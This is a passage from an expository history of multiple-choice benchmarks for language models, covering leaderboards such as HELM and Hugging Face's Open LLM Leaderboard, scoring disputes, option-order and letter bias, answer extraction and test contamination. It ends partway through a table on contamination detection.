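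MMMU, another set from 2023, applies the idea to college-level questions with pictures, most of them multiple-choice. Google presented Gemini Ultra's score of 62.4% as evidence that the model could reason about images, and as a lead of more than five points over GPT-4's 56.8%. The methods again differed, because Gemini Ultra answered each question 32 times and was scored on its most common answer. With one answer per question, as GPT-4 had given, it scored 59.4%. The comparison used only 900 questions, so a lead of 2.6 points could be luck.

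Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat popular falsehoods, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Developers reported scores on both its free-answer and multiple-choice versions as a measure of truthfulness. Lin and colleagues found that larger models did worse, but DeepMind found the opposite with Gopher, the first model to do clearly better than guessing on the multiple-choice version. Chinchilla then scored 43.6% with no examples in the prompt, 58.5% with five and 66.7% with ten. Ten examples are unlikely to have made the model more truthful, and may simply have shown it that the popular answer was usually wrong.

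A low score can be the goal on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li, Hendrycks and many colleagues released in 2024. Its more than 3,600 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security cover knowledge related to making weapons or attacking computers, but leave out the most dangerous details. Researchers took a high score as a warning that a model could help someone cause serious harm. They also used the test to check methods for removing such knowledge, which should bring the WMDP score down to the chance level of 25% without lowering the MMLU score. A score near 25% doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a model may fail to pick the right letter but still write out the information when asked in another way.

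## Public leaderboards and disputed scores, 2022 to 2025

When Google compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4, it chose the test, the prompts and the scoring procedure. On a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by benchmark scores, the organisers make those choices for every model. Two leaderboards became especially influential, one started by Stanford University in 2022 and the other in 2023 by Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models for download. In June 2023 a dispute over a single MMLU score drew attention to how much a ranking could depend on the software used to produce it.

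### Stanford's HELM

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) chose 16 core tasks and found that models had previously been tested on an average of 17.9% of them. The original papers on two major models, Google's T5 and one from Anthropic, had no test in common. Even scores on the same test could be hard to compare, as on HellaSwag, where some developers had fine-tuned their models first and others had only prompted them.

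The Stanford project, known as HELM, ran 30 models from 12 organisations and raised the average share of core tests each model had been run on to 96.0%. All models got the same prompts, generally with five solved examples. The core tasks included multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, as well as summarising news articles, ranking search results and detecting toxic comments. Where they could, the researchers measured six things besides accuracy, including calibration and how well a model coped with typing errors. Including 26 further tasks on narrower subjects, the work took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the others. The team published every prompt and answer.

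HELM ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over all the tasks. A plain average of the scores would mean little, because summaries and multiple-choice answers are scored on different scales. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) identifies mean win rate as a Borda count, a method of counting ranked votes.

A win rate ignores the size of a lead. It also depends on which other models are in the table, so adding models can reverse the order of two existing ones even if their answers stay the same. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. If they are the only models, A has a win rate of 67% and B has 33%. Now add two models that lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but beat A on the third, where B comes first. A stays at 67%, because it beats all three rivals on two tasks and none on the third.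 B rises to 78%, because it beats two of its three rivals on each of the first two tasks and all three on the last.

Using one prompt for every model also didn't suit every model equally. OPT, a Meta model with 175 billion parameters, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when the researchers scored each ending separately, without solved examples. It scored 30.2% when the prompt gave five solved examples and then listed all four endings as in an exam. Corrected for guessing, its score fell from 72% to 7%. OPT probably had the same trouble with letters as GPT-3. Because the better method differed between models, Liang and colleagues saw a "fundamental challenge" in choosing a fair standard.

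### The Open LLM Leaderboard

A team at Hugging Face tried to reproduce and compare the results of several published models, but found it nearly impossible because developers gave scores without the code that produced them. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the team therefore set up the Open LLM Leaderboard to test models under identical conditions. It covered models that anyone can download. Users submitted the models, and Hugging Face tested them when its computers were otherwise idle, using the Evaluation Harness, a free program from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. The first four tests were ARC's Challenge set, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, all multiple-choice.

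More than 2 million people visited the leaderboard in the ten months before June 2024, and about 300,000 used it each month. By then Hugging Face had tested some 7,400 models. Many came from hobbyists and small companies, who could use the leaderboard to compare their work with Meta's for free. But a high rank did not always mean that a model was useful. Some models near the top were experiments made by fine-tuning or merging existing models in more than 20 successive steps, and many of the tested models had few users.

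### The dispute over LLaMA's MMLU score

In spring 2023 Falcon, a model with 40 billion parameters from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, ranked above Meta's largest LLaMA model on the leaderboard. According to Analytics India Magazine, Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, promoted the result and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned it. Another researcher, Yao Fu, then ran MMLU himself with ordinary prompts, and LLaMA scored higher than Falcon. The leaderboard's software gave LLaMA 48.8% on MMLU, while Meta had published a score of 63.4%.

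Hugging Face investigated by running eight models through three programs: the original MMLU code from Berkeley, which Meta had adapted; HELM's code; and the January 2023 version of the Harness, which had produced the leaderboard's first scores. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that all three programs gave the models the same questions with lettered options, but then compared different probabilities.

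One MMLU question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The gold answer, A, is that it damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism. Option D, the shortest, is that it reduced global use of the US dollar. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives 30% probability to the word "It", which could begin a written-out answer. The table shows made-up figures for the four options.

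| Option | Probability of the letter | Log probability of the letter | Log probability of the option's text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gold answer) | 20% | −1.6 | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| B | 12% | −2.1 | −3.3 | −5.4 |
| C | 5% | −3.0 | −3.0 | −6.0 |
| D | 3% | −3.5 | −0.9 | −4.4 |

The three programs would mark this model as follows:

- The original program compares only the four letters. A is the most probable, so the answer is right.
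- HELM's program takes the most probable token of all. That is "It", so the answer is wrong, even if the model would have gone on to write out option A. Hugging Face's own illustration is a model that prefers the word "Zygote" to any of the letters.
- The Harness compares the probability of each letter followed by the option's full text. D has the highest total, so the answer is wrong.

The next table gives the real results for the eight models.

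| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon 40B came first with the Harness but third with the other two programs. The smaller Falcon went from last place with the original program to fifth with the Harness, just ahead of the LLaMA model of the same size.

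The original program and HELM's agreed to within 2.4 points on every model, so the "Zygote" problem seems to have been rare. Five solved examples are usually enough to get a model to reply with a letter. With identical prompts, HELM's rule could never give a higher score than the original, because a letter that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. Yet five of the eight models scored slightly higher with HELM's program, so those differences must come from something else, such as the slightly different wording of the prompts.

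Compared with the original program, the Harness lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones. LLaMA 65B lost 15 points, while the three weakest models gained between 7 and 10. Those three were close to the 25% chance level when they had to choose a letter. Scoring the text of the options, as the Harness did, is closer to the cloze format, which suits weak models better. The Harness scores were therefore not simply wrong, and may even have been more informative for the weakest models, but they were not comparable with the scores in Meta's paper.

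A bug in the Harness may have been another cause. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion on the leaderboard's forum, a user reported that the Harness had split text into tokens incorrectly for LLaMA models, and that a later version would raise their scores by about 5 points on average.

Hugging Face warned that a developer who had reproduced LLaMA perfectly and tested it with the Harness would have thought the training had failed. It considered adopting the program that gave the highest average score, reasoning that a test should bring out as much of a model's ability as possible. It thought this was the original program, although HELM's average over the eight models was slightly higher, 42.6% against 42.3%. But it worried that the original program might help weak models too much by limiting the choice to four letters. Volunteers eventually rewrote the MMLU part of the Harness to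 work like the original, and Hugging Face began retesting all its models.

This made the leaderboard's own scores comparable, but developers could still publish whatever figures they liked elsewhere. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts, such as Google's figure for Gemini Ultra. The Stanford group published its own scores for all 57 subjects, using the same simple prompts for every model.

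### New tests and scores corrected for chance

Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's tests in June 2024. Models had reached its human baselines on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. It also suspected that some models had trained on test questions, and other researchers had found errors in MMLU. The new version used six tests:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.
- GPQA, science questions that experts wrote to be hard for anyone outside their field.
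- MuSR, puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries.
- BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than people.
- The hardest problems from MATH, a set of school mathematics competition questions with free answers.
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as including a certain word.

Hugging Face also began correcting each score for chance before averaging, which changes how much each test counts. If the share of answers one model knows is 10 percentage points higher than another's, and both guess blindly on the rest, their accuracies differ by 5 points on a two-option test, 9 points on a ten-option test and 10 points on a test with free answers. A plain average therefore gives the two-option test half the weight of the free-answer test, while the correction gives them equal weight.

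In an example from Hugging Face, model A scores 0% on a free-answer test and 52% on a two-option test, while model B scores 10% and 40%. A has the higher plain average, 26 to 25. Correcting for guessing reduces A's 52% to 4. B's 40% would become −20, but Hugging Face treats it as unlucky guessing and counts it as zero, so B leads by 5 to 2. With the full −20, B would average −5 and A would still lead, so the reversal depends on not counting negative scores. Not counting them also gives pure guessing an average slightly above zero, because scores below chance no longer offset scores above it.

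The 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2, trained to follow instructions, led the new table with an average of 43.02, ahead of Llama 3 with 36.67. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, some models moved by as many as 59 places between the old and new versions. Oddly, the version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions got a corrected score of 4.92 on GPQA, while the version without that training got 19.67. Hugging Face wondered whether the extra training had damaged the model's expert knowledge. It may instead have changed how the model responded to that style of prompt, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

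Tests with free answers also had scoring faults, so multiple-choice questions were not unusually fragile in this respect. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems in the first version of the leaderboard, the software had cut answers off at a colon, so some capable but wordy models scored zero. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes a similar fault on MATH. The program had rejected some correct answers because of their formatting, and in February 2025 Hugging Face rescored 3,751 models. The average MATH score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

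Neither version of the leaderboard did much to reward a model for answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that this answer generally earned no credit on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval, which were also part of a newer HELM leaderboard. Correcting the total score for chance doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a blind guess still earns more on average than a blank answer.

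### Why Hugging Face retired the leaderboard

The leaderboard stopped accepting models on 13 March 2025, with results for 4,576 models in its second version. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the leaderboard's creators stopped because models were improving at extended reasoning and at working as agents (carrying out tasks over many steps), and the six tests didn't measure those abilities. Hugging Face's evaluation team now lists the project as archived, with over 11,000 models tested since 2023.

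In a post on the company's site the next day, burtenshaw recommended several other leaderboards, including Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' replies, and GAIA, which tests agents. One user replied that the alternatives covered only the big providers, which left independent developers with nowhere to compare their own models with others. He would have kept the leaderboard and changed its tests every few months.

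In February 2026, Hugging Face introduced Community Evals, a decentralised system that links each model's page to benchmark results and shows who submitted them and when. According to InfoQ (2026), scores on traditional benchmarks still varied with how people ran them.

### How common the format was

In their 2025 paper, Balepur and colleagues classed as multiple-choice 32% of the tasks in HELM, 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. The last figure counts each task in BIG-Bench Hard separately, and they classed 21 of those tasks as multiple-choice. The leaderboard's average, however, gave BIG-Bench Hard as a whole the same weight as each of the other five tests. When BIG-Bench Hard is counted as one test, four of the six tests, or 67%, were multiple-choice.

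Balepur and colleagues think this is far too much, given what people use chatbots for. They estimate from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that at most 7.2% of requests ask the model to judge or compare things, which is the closest most users come to asking a multiple-choice question. Most requests are for writing, code or explanations.

A test that doesn't resemble everyday use can still be useful if it predicts how well a model will do there. Hugging Face defended its choice of MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard partly by pointing out that their scores tended to agree with people's preferences in Chatbot Arena. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the models vary greatly in size. Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so two tests can rank models similarly even if they measure different skills. Kearns argues that the general ability factor earlier studies extracted from benchmark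 scores was largely a stand-in for model size.

New benchmarks had more varied answer formats than the leaderboards. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most covered from 2018 or 2020 to 2024. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then selected and reviewed 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an existing one. The table shows the form of answer these benchmarks asked for.

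| Form of answer | Used at least partly | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
| Short free response, a few words | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Structured output, such as a data file | 21.1% | 8.6% |

Free response was slightly more common overall, but multiple choice was slightly more common as a benchmark's only format. When the two kinds of free response are combined, however, at least 31.0% of benchmarks used only free response, compared with 18.5% that used only multiple choice. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately.

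The review and the leaderboard counts measure different things. The review would count MMLU once, the same as a benchmark that nobody used again. A leaderboard runs a handful of existing tests on thousands of models, so its organisers have strong reasons to prefer tests that are cheap and easy to score automatically, such as multiple-choice tests. BIG-Bench Hard had about 5,500 questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, so testing 4,576 models on it produced about 25 million answers.

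Organisers sometimes converted other kinds of tasks to multiple choice. In the Open LLM Leaderboard's version of BIG-Bench Hard, a task about counting objects came with as many as 19 options, although the natural answer is just a number. *VHELM* (2024), a version of HELM for models that also process images, turned tasks into multiple-choice questions wherever possible to make scoring fast and consistent without human judges.

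## Order, labels and reading the answer, 2021 to 2026

Once Hugging Face had repaired its leaderboard's software, every model got the same prompt and the same scoring rule. But someone still had to choose the order and labels of the options and how a program would read the reply, none of which depends on what the model knows. In 2021, Zihao Zhao and colleagues had traced GPT-3's sensitivity to the instructions and solved examples in its prompt to a bias towards certain answers. From 2023, researchers measured how much such biases could change scores on MMLU and similar tests.

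### The same options in a different order

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reordered the options of questions from five sets and tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on them. The table shows each model's accuracy with the original order, then the lowest and highest accuracy the researchers could get by using the correct answer to choose an order for each question.

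| Questions | Options | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, range | InstructGPT, original | InstructGPT, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 84.3% | 71.7–94.6% | 72.3% | 48.3–91.4% |
| Logical deduction (BIG-Bench) | 3 | 92.3% | 84.2–97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6–98.7% |
| Abstract algebra (MMLU) | 4 | 57.0% | 27.0–80.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–72.0% |
| High-school chemistry (MMLU) | 4 | 71.9% | 48.3–90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3–82.8% |
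| Professional law (MMLU) | 4 | 66.1% | 53.4–78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7–74.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the gap between these extremes as 13 to 75 points. Shuffling the options at random would not produce swings that large. A model that always answers A would range from 0 to 100% on this measure, but would score about 25% on any ordinary shuffle of a four-option test. The low end is more informative, because it is roughly the share of questions a model gets right whatever the order. For GPT-4 on abstract algebra, that share is 27%, less than half its normal score. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised it only to 34%.

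Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that order matters when a model is uncertain between two or three options. For example, in a CommonsenseQA question about what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, the options include both "overpriced" and "expensive". Reordering also changed InstructGPT's answer on more than 60% of the questions where it changed GPT-4's. The effect was strongest when the two most likely options were first and last, and weaker when they were next to each other.

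Asking each question with its options in ten random orders and taking the most common answer raised InstructGPT's scores by 1 to 8 points and GPT-4's by at most 2, but it required ten times as much computing.

### Preferred letters

An option that moves from first place to last usually also changes its label from A to D, so reordering the options doesn't separate a bias toward the position from a bias toward the letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC's Challenge set and CommonsenseQA. Most were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and one was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT.

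Researchers moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same letter. A Llama model with 30 billion parameters, which normally scored 53.1%, got 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score ranged from 60.9% when the answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C. With every answer at A, the Llama model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was normally 14 points ahead.

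To measure this selection bias, Zheng and colleagues computed a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of the four accuracies. The result should be near zero for a model with no preference. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. When they scrambled the labels, so that the options might appear as B, D, A and C, the figure was still 5.1. When they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option, it fell to 1.0 with almost no loss of accuracy, which showed that the model's preference was mostly for particular letters.

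The evidence is weaker for the other models. Removing the labels halved the average bias on MMLU, from 12.4 points to 6.0. But for the open models, it also meant scoring the text of each option instead of its letter, so the effect of the labels can't be isolated. The bias of the 30-billion-parameter Llama fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, and that of a Llama 2 model rose. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, replaced A to D with rare symbols and found that shuffling either the symbols or the options still changed the bias unpredictably. Letters seem to cause much of the effect, but position matters too, and the relative influence of each differs from model to model.

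Zheng and colleagues found that models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, preferred different letters, so the preference probably doesn't come from one letter being the right answer more often in the training data. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order didn't reduce its preference for certain letters.

### Dividing out the preference

The most reliable correction is to ask each question several times, rotating the options so that each one appears once with every label, and average each option's probabilities. With four options, this takes four times as much computation. Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe, a method that needs less computation because it rotates the options for only a small sample of questions. It uses that sample to estimate the model's bias toward each letter, then applies the estimate to the remaining questions.

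The method assumes that the probability a model gives a letter is proportional to its bias toward that letter multiplied by the probability it would give the option beside it if the letters had no effect. The following example uses made-up figures and two options, X and Y.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| X at A, Y at B | 90% | 10% |
| Y at A, X at B | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 67.1% | 22.4% |
| Rescaled to add up to 100% | 75% | 25% |

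X and Y have each appeared at A once, so the effect of their content cancels out in the geometric mean (the average of the logarithms, converted back). This leaves a 3 to 1 bias toward A. PriDe averages these biases across the sampled questions to get one estimate for the whole test.

Suppose the model is given a new question once and assigns 60% to A and 40% to B. Dividing by its bias toward each letter gives 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for A and 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for B. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these are 33% and 67%, so the corrected answer is B. The method never uses the correct answers. It mostly changes low-confidence answers, usually to the option the model had ranked second.

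When PriDe uses 5% of the questions as its sample, a four-option test takes only 15% more computing. On ARC's Challenge set, this cut the average bias from about 10.9 points to 5.3 and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Rotating the options of every question cut the bias to about 2.3 points and raised accuracy by 5.7. PriDe therefore saves computing but gives up most of the possible gain in accuracy. It can also increase a small bias, as it did for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, where the bias rose from 2.3 points to 5.2. The saving largely disappears for models that don't reveal their probabilities, because the researchers had to sample 100 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to estimate them.

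### How far ranks moved

Models do not all prefer the same letter, so the preference matters more when comparing them. Alzahrani and colleagues, at Saudi Arabia's National Center for AI, ran 11 open models on more than 20 variations of MMLU. Their abstract gives eight places as the largest change in ranking, but their detailed results include a change of ten.

When every correct answer was at A, the smallest Llama 2 model rose from last place to first, scoring 66.4%. Its normal score was 41.8%, and with every correct answer at D it scored 23.4%, slightly worse than guessing. Of the 55 pairs of models, 15 changed order. This test is artificial, since a real one spreads its correct answers over all four letters and a preference for one letter partly cancels out. The Llama 2 model averaged 39% over the four positions, not far from its normal score.

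More ordinary edits also changed the rankings. Yi-6B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, came third in the normal letter format but seventh or eighth when the researchers replaced the labels with rare symbols or used the cloze format. It had started only a hundredth of a point ahead of the fourth model, though, and when many models have similar scores, small differences can move a model several places. The same caution applies to an experiment that shuffled the options, in which Yi-6B fell from third to ninth. The experiment covered only three subjects, with about 300 questions, to avoid options such as "both A and B". The standard error of each score was close to 3 points, and seven of the 11 models had started within 7 points of one another. Yi-6B's score fell by 8.3 points, however, which is harder to attribute to chance.

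Models' ranks stayed nearly the same when Alzahrani and colleagues left the subject's name out of the prompt, ended it with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", or took the solved examples from a different subject. They recommend showing all the options but scoring the text of each one, much as the Open LLM Leaderboard's software did before its rewrite. This reduced the bias but usually lowered accuracy somewhat, and they acknowledge that it doesn't make rankings fully stable.

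### Taking the right answer away

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed the correct answer instead of reordering the options. They replaced it with "none of the other answers", which then became correct, to test whether models with nearly perfect scores on medical exams reason about a case or recognise familiar patterns. They tested both ordinary models and models that reason at length, and accuracy fell. The argument is that a doctor who has worked out the diagnosis should notice that it is missing, while a model that matches patterns will pick whichever remaining option looks most familiar.

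But the altered question is also harder, because a model has to reject every other option outright instead of just finding the best one. Medical questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and once the best option is removed, the second best may be quite defensible. Models may also avoid "none of the above" for reasons that have little to do with medicine, as Anthropic's largest model had done in Kadavath and colleagues' tests.

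The fall in scores is good evidence that the original scores depended on seeing the right answer, and so overstate how well the models would do without a list of options. It is weaker evidence about reasoning. Giving doctors the same altered questions would show how much of the fall comes from the questions being harder, and including some questions where "none of the other answers" is wrong would show how much comes from the models avoiding that option.

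### Reading the answer

Most early studies of selection bias measured only the probabilities of the first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) tests whether the written answers of models trained to follow instructions are just as sensitive, and concludes in its title that these models are more robust than people think. However, written answers must be interpreted, usually by a program that searches for fixed patterns, such as "The answer is C", or by another language model.

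Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with human readers in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*. They ran eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ARC's Challenge set, OpenBookQA and MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions. Four people then read 1,000 of the MMLU-Redux replies and recorded which option, if any, each reply gave as its answer. The table shows how well each method agreed with them, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. xFinder is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to extract answers.

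| Prompt | First token | Patterns | xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 74.7 | 90.7 | 95.8 |
| Reason before answering | – | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| Answer in a fixed format | 94.1 | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| Five solved examples | 90.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 |

All the methods worked well when the prompt kept the model to a short, fixed reply. They did worse when the model could write freely, and the choice of method could then change the conclusion. When replies were scored by pattern matching, the eight models averaged 57.6% on MMLU-Redux if they reasoned first and 57.7% if they answered in a fixed format, so reasoning seemed useless. With xFinder, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%. Pattern matching had found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned replies, and in 11.3% of those in science and mathematics, where reasoning helped most.

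xFinder had faults of its own. In one reply, a model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then ended with "B. Africa". The human readers treated such replies as having no valid answer. Out of 1,000 made-up replies of this kind, xFinder rejected only 1.9%. This is partly a matter of convention, since an exam marker would just accept the box the student ticked. A more serious fault is that xFinder sometimes answered the question itself. Given ambiguous replies to ARC questions that settled on no option, it named one in up to 68% of cases, and was right in 82% of those. A model could thus get marks for what its marker knows.

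Molfese and colleagues tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters. Larger models probably follow a requested format more reliably, which would make their answers easier to read, but they also tend to write longer reasoning.

### Reading the wrong position

First-token scoring can also fail completely without anyone noticing. In an experiment published in September 2026, Guo and colleagues asked models to forecast how many out of 100 readers would answer a multiple-choice question correctly after seeing only a short note about the passage. The models had to choose one of five numbers, but several answered the question quoted in the prompt instead, because it ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D.

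On 240 passages, the forecasts of three Qwen3 models from Alibaba were no better than chance. Given a question the reader got right and one the reader got wrong, the forecast was higher for the first only 49% of the time. Guo and colleagues then started the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about" and read the next token, which raised the figure to 62%. With this opening, all nine open models tested typically put more than half of the probability on the five numbers, up from less than half before.

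That made the forecasts readable, but by average squared error they were still slightly worse than always saying 50%. For two of the models, Mistral and Falcon, part of the trouble was a missing space at the end of the prompt, which made a space or a new line the most likely next token.

The experiment used an unusual prompt. An ordinary MMLU prompt requests the same letters that the program scores, so the problem is more likely in software that quotes a question but requests something else, such as a judgment of whether a proposed answer is true. Guo and colleagues found it in lm-polygraph, a free program for estimating a model's confidence. On 500 MMLU questions, one of the program's standard estimates was no better than chance at separating the Qwen3 models' right answers from their wrong ones. Checking for the fault requires token probabilities, so outsiders can't check models whose developers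 withhold them.

### Scoring consistency

One proposed remedy is to give full credit only for knowledge that survives changes to the options. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, make many versions of each question, always keeping the gold answer. Some versions shuffle the options, some replace a distractor with "none of the above", and some pair the gold answer with a single distractor. They then lower the model's ordinary accuracy according to how far it exceeds the strict score, the share of questions the model gets right in every version:

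adjusted score = accuracy × (1 − (accuracy − strict score)).

On 1,273 medical exam questions with five options, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had an accuracy of 85% and a strict score of 73%, which gives an adjusted score of about 75%. MedLlama3, a much smaller medical model, had an accuracy of 74% but a strict score of 18%, which gives an adjusted score of about 32%. Another small medical model was one point behind MedLlama3 in accuracy but ten points ahead in adjusted score.

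The strict score is the most useful part. The adjusted score can fall when a model gets more of the original questions right. For a model with a strict score of 18%, this happens once accuracy passes 59%. But the strict score is very demanding. A model with an independent 99% chance of being right on each version would pass all 26 versions of a question only 77% of the time. Running 26 versions also takes 26 times the computing, or 20 times for a four-option test.

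GPT-4o is the newest leading model in these studies of option order, and its results suggest that the problem had shrunk but not disappeared. Its average accuracy on the ten versions that kept five options was 86%, practically the same as on the originals. Yet about one in seven of its originally correct answers changed in at least one of the 26 versions. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, and order can have little effect on a score that is already close to 100%. Order could still matter on harder tests, where a model is often unsure.

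### Training on several formats

Consistency scoring changes the test, but Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to change the model in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They took 11,842 questions from six multiple-choice sets, including MMLU and C-Eval, and had language models rewrite each as a true-or-false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open question. Each format had three wordings, and a model had to get at least two of them right to get credit for the question in that format.

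GLM4-9B, an open Chinese model with 9 billion parameters, answered 47.7% of the questions correctly as multiple choice but only 26.6% as open questions. Part of that gap is due to the help that options give. It answered only 12.1% of the questions correctly in all four formats.

The researchers then fine-tuned it on other questions from the same collection. The table compares training on every question in all four formats, with 30% of the questions expanded in this way, and on multiple choice alone. The 30% were the questions on which the original model was most inconsistent.

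| Training | Relative amount of training data | Multiple choice | Open question | Right in all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 1.9 | 53.2% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in four formats | 1.9 | 51.1% | 30.7% | 17.8% |
| All questions in four formats | 4.0 | 52.7% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

Training on multiple-choice questions raised the multiple-choice score by more than 5 points but did not improve the other two measures. A developer who reported only the multiple-choice score would seem to have made a more knowledgeable model. Mixed training improved all three measures, and expanding 30% of the questions achieved about three quarters of the gain in consistency with less than half the data.

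Full training also improved Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from 6.7% to 13.4% in all four formats. But size helped more than training. A GLM4 model with 32 billion parameters reached 26.0% without this training and 31.1% with it. The training also helped little on other questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, full training raised GLM4-9B's accuracy by about 1 point on multiple-choice and open questions, and by almost nothing on true-or-false ones.

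## Leaked, wrong and guessable questions, 2020 to 2026

Some questions have faults that shuffling the options or rereading the replies can't fix. A question may have appeared in a model's training data, the answer marked correct may be wrong, or the options may give away the answer. As people came to judge models by their scores on MMLU and a few other test sets, researchers checked the questions for these faults and worked out how much each fault changed the scores.

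### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, was almost certain to affect MMLU, because students had copied its questions from free web pages and developers train their models on much of the web. A model that has memorized a question can answer it without understanding the subject.

The simplest check for leaked questions is to search the training text for long runs of words that also occur in a test question. Developers can do this with their own data, but they rarely publish all of it, so outsiders have to search public text collections or the web. A search for exact wording misses questions that someone has reworded or translated. It can also raise false alarms, because a short question may occur in ordinary text.

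In *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), Yucheng Li and colleagues scored how much of a test question's wording appeared on a matching page, from 0 to 1. They treated 0.8 or more as a leak, which allowed for small differences in wording. One MMLU question scored 0.93 against a page that also gave the answer. Another matched a page that would help a model much less, because it had neither the options nor the answer.

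*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method by searching Google for each question and its gold answer, then having GPT-5 decide whether the results contained the question in the same or nearly the same words. Of the MMLU questions sampled, 45% were online. Ten models averaged 85% on those and 75% on the rest. If memorization explained the whole gap, it would add about 4.5 points to the overall score, but questions that people post online may also be easier. On TruthfulQA, where 47% of the sampled questions were online, the models did slightly worse on those than on the others.

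Web searches also miss many questions that are online. This one found almost none of the HellaSwag questions, although anyone can download the whole set. But a question on the web may not be in a particular model's training data.

The researchers also searched six public collections of training text for the exact wording of 229 questions. The results agreed little better than chance with what people had found when they looked for the same questions on the web. Some disagreement is natural, since the web differs from an old copy of part of it. But a search that flags nearly every question is of little use, and the published figures imply that the search of one collection flagged about 217 of them, while people had found only 123.

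Chunyuan Deng and colleagues tested whether a model had memorized a question by hiding one of the wrong options and asking the model to supply it. A model that knows the subject can work out the correct answer, but a wrong option could be almost anything, so a word-for-word match suggests that the model has seen the question before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a text search with tests that hid either an option or a word, using the same 513 MMLU questions. The table adds the web search for comparison.

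| Method | MMLU questions flagged |
|---|---|
| Text search | 13.8% |
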